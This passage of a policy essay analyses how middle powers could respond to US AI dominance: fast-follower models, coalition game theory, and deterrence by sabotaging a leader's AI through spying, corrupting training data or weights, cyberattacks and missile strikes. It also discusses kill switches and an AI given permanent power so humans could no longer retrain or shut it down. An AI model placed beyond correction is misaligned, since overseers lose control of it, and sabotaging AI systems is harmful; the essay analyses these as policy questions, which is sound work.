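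In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Leicht said that delaying the project by six months would add at least $100 billion to its cost, because chips would be harder to get and American companies would be further ahead. He does not expect the project to happen. Even if it went well, it might take two years to produce a frontier model, which would be too late if an intelligence explosion came first.

### A model four months behind

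A cheaper option is to build a "fast follower", a model that stays a few months behind the frontier. Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* recommends a shared open model one or two steps behind the best ones, to keep the market competitive. Tom Reed, who interviewed Leicht for 80,000 Hours, suggested that the United States might welcome one as an alternative to Chinese open models.

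Leicht doubts it. If the open model stayed four months behind, American companies would have only four months to sell each new ability before a free version appeared. American security agencies would have the same four months to prepare before terrorists and hostile states could download it.

He also doubts that a fast follower would be much cheaper. A developer that worked independently would spend nearly as much as the leader to produce a worse model. One that imitated the leader would spend less, but would have nothing to imitate if the leader kept its best models secret. In any case, following would not protect a country from whatever the United States could do with a four-month lead. If the United States sold its best models freely, the country could buy them instead.

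This argument is too strong, because there are many possibilities between unrestricted sale and complete secrecy. In Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger's model, even a fairly small alternative supplier greatly weakens a near-monopolist. An AI model four months behind the leader's could therefore limit what the leader could charge for everyday AI, and keep offices and hospitals working after a cutoff. Leicht himself suggests in *Import Imperatives* that European allies keep a developer such as France's Mistral as a shared fallback.

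### Using the leader's AI well

In *The Race Worth Winning* (2026), Leicht and Ball argue that middle powers should compete at using frontier AI in their governments and economies. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) also accepts that no middle power can match the United States or China alone, but argues that middle powers together can preserve some choice between the two. These proposals would cost far less than building a frontier model, and a richer country can better afford to resist coercion.

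When a country uses more foreign AI, the leader's companies would lose more revenue by cutting it off, as Davidson points out, but the country would lose more too. If it provides 3 percent of those companies' revenue and uses their AI for 40 percent of its office work, a cutoff would hurt the country far more than the companies. By Hirschman's reasoning, adoption helps the country's bargaining position only if it can switch to another supplier. Chatham House suggests requiring the government's AI systems to work with several suppliers' models. Japan and Singapore could manage this, but many countries lack the expertise.

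Leicht's idea of hosting data centres in return for access depends on building them quickly. He told 80,000 Hours that a country able to provide a gigawatt of capacity within one to two years could ask an AI company for the same access American customers get. Such access would be harder to negotiate for military models, because the American government would care more about security than about a company's contracts.

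A trailing state could create a new chokepoint by specialising in something the leader needs, but it would have to keep control of it. Google bought Britain's DeepMind in 2014 for over $500 million, and Chatham House considers Britain's failure to keep the company a major strategic loss. Nobody knows which companies will be as important in the 2030s as ASML is now, so a government could easily invest in the wrong ones.

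### Why states might settle separately

Almost all of these options work better if many states use them together, but each state may have a reason to let the others resist. For example, a leader might make the same demand of ten equal states. If all ten settle, each loses 11. Each state that resists weakens the leader's position and reduces every other state's loss by 1, but the resisting state itself loses an extra 2.

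| One state's choice | If the other nine settle | If the other nine resist |
|---|---|---|
| Settle | Loses 11 | Loses 2 |
| Resist | Loses 13 | Loses 4 |

If all ten states resist, each loses 4. But whatever the others do, each state loses 2 less by settling than by resisting. If all ten settle for that reason, each loses 11.

The leader can make settling even more attractive by offering one state special terms. Leicht imagines the United States offering Britain huge data-centre investments and an exemption from export controls, and asks whether anyone could count on Britain to refuse.

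A coalition can change these payoffs. If each state paid a deposit of 3 that it would lose by settling, a state that settled while the others resisted would lose 5, compared with 4 if it kept resisting. The leader would then have to pay it more than 1 to settle. Leicht's version makes members hand over most of their money at the start, with no way to get it back. The coalition could also compensate any member the leader punished. Liu's *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (2026) recommends small groups of partners with complementary strengths, whose members would find it easier to monitor each other and agree on such payments.

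The prospect of later demands can also hold a coalition together. If one defection ended the coalition for good, the defector would save 2 now but lose 11 instead of 4 in the next dispute. A state would therefore stay if it thought the chance of another dispute was above about 29 percent. A very fast AI race could remove this incentive. States that expected the leader to be unstoppable by the next dispute would have no reason to preserve the coalition for that dispute, and each would try to get the best deal it could now.

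### Threatening to sabotage the leader's AI

A trailing state could try to stop the leader from getting too far ahead. Hendrycks and colleagues propose a form of deterrence they call mutual assured AI malfunction, in which rivals would sabotage any state's attempt to gain dominance through superintelligence. The rivals could begin by spying, then secretly corrupt the training data or the model's weights. If that failed, they could openly launch cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power systems and, as a last resort, fire missiles at the data centre.

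Hendrycks and colleagues think the superpowers are already vulnerable to each other in this way. Data centres above ground can't be defended against hypersonic missiles, and building one underground could take three to five times as long. To make the threat less likely to start a war by accident, they recommend that rivals state clearly how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and allow inspections.

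China and Russia could plausibly make such a threat. Most middle powers could attempt a cyberattack, but a missile strike on American soil would provoke devastating retaliation.

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Delaney divides the argument for deterrence into three steps. Delaney gives a 70 percent chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to strip it of nearly all its power. If China does expect this, Delaney gives a 60 percent chance that it will use sabotage to delay American AI by at least six months. If it succeeds, Delaney gives a 60 percent chance that the United States will back down instead of risking a world war. Together, these estimates give about a 25 percent chance that all three steps hold, so someone can find each step likely and still doubt the conclusion. The estimates are one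 researcher's judgement.

Trailing states may find it hard to know when to act, because the leader could increase its compute and the size of its training runs a little at a time, so that no single increase seemed to justify an attack. Delaney replies that an unclear limit can still deter. Russia doesn't know exactly which flight into NATO airspace would get its aircraft shot down, but the possibility makes it more careful. A sudden breakthrough in algorithms would be harder to deal with, because rivals might not learn of it in time.

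Sabotage may also get harder as the leader advances. The leader's AI could find and repair the flaws that foreign hackers relied on, and the leader could spread training across many sites. If cyberattacks and secret sabotage stopped working, rivals could threaten only missile strikes, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think would be dangerously unstable. Even successful sabotage might not delay the leader long enough. In Gan's model, a follower six months behind needs twelve months to catch up with a leader that has stopped completely, so a six-month delay would leave the follower still behind.

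The United States might respond to an attack on its data centres as it would to an attack on its economy or armed forces, since both increasingly depend on them. Delaney thinks China could reduce this risk by starting with small cyberattacks and leaving time for negotiation. China could also offer to limit its own AI, which would make it easier for an American president to slow down without appearing to surrender. A threat to attack data centres, like a threat of nuclear retaliation, is believable only when far more is at stake than a tariff.

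### Binding the leader

Middle powers could ask for a way to disable the leader's data centres as part of an agreement. In Davidson's plan, they would keep supplying chips to the United States, which would keep giving them access to its AI. They would also get kill switches on American data centres, to use if the United States broke the agreement once it had superintelligence. Davidson credits the idea to the AI Futures Project and mentions a variant in which the United States would put its data centres somewhere easy to attack, such as space.

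If the United States would gain 10 by breaking the agreement and lose 50 if its allies used the kill switches, it would keep the agreement as long as it saw more than a one-in-five chance that the allies would use the switches and that they would work. The allies might hesitate, because they would lose the same AI and could expect retaliation. The leader could also build secret data centres without switches, or use its AI to find a way round them. Davidson thinks governments would demand kill switches only late in the race, when the leader might already be able to do both.

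The second stage of Davidson's plan is meant for when middle powers can no longer restrain the leader from outside. They would ask the leader to build a superintelligence that refuses to attack other states or interfere with their sovereignty. The leader could still grow as rich as it liked and would give up only the option of conquest, which Davidson thinks the United States doesn't much want anyway. Other countries would then have less reason to attack the leader's data centres or threaten nuclear war. The commitment could also make the leader's other demands easier to accept, since states often refuse a demand because they fear further ones.

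Davidson seriously doubts that anyone could make this commitment permanent. A future American government might retrain the AI, switch it off, build a stronger one without the restriction, or bomb the data centres it ran on. To rule this out, the United States would have to hand the AI military and political power for good. Davidson says this might seem insane to Americans. They would also need great confidence that the AI's other goals were safe, because they could no longer correct it.

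Other countries would struggle to verify the commitment too. Inspectors might confirm that the developers had trained the AI to refuse, but they would also have to establish that no combination of people and other AIs could overpower it. Davidson compares this second task to predicting who would win a civil war.

He expects any real version to be gradual. The United States would give more and more control to AI that refuses to crush other states, with no clear point at which people could no longer take that control back. Middle powers would therefore have to trust the United States for much of the process. He advises them to start pressing now, while they still have some leverage, for openness about the rules that govern the American government's AI and for military AI that obeys international law.

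An AI that refused only to attack or subjugate other states would still let the leader impose tariffs and charge high prices for its technology. Davidson suggests also training the AI to give other countries equal access to frontier AI, which would protect them from some of this economic pressure. But the leader would probably be much less willing to agree to this, because it would give up a valuable source of profit and influence as well as the option of conquest.
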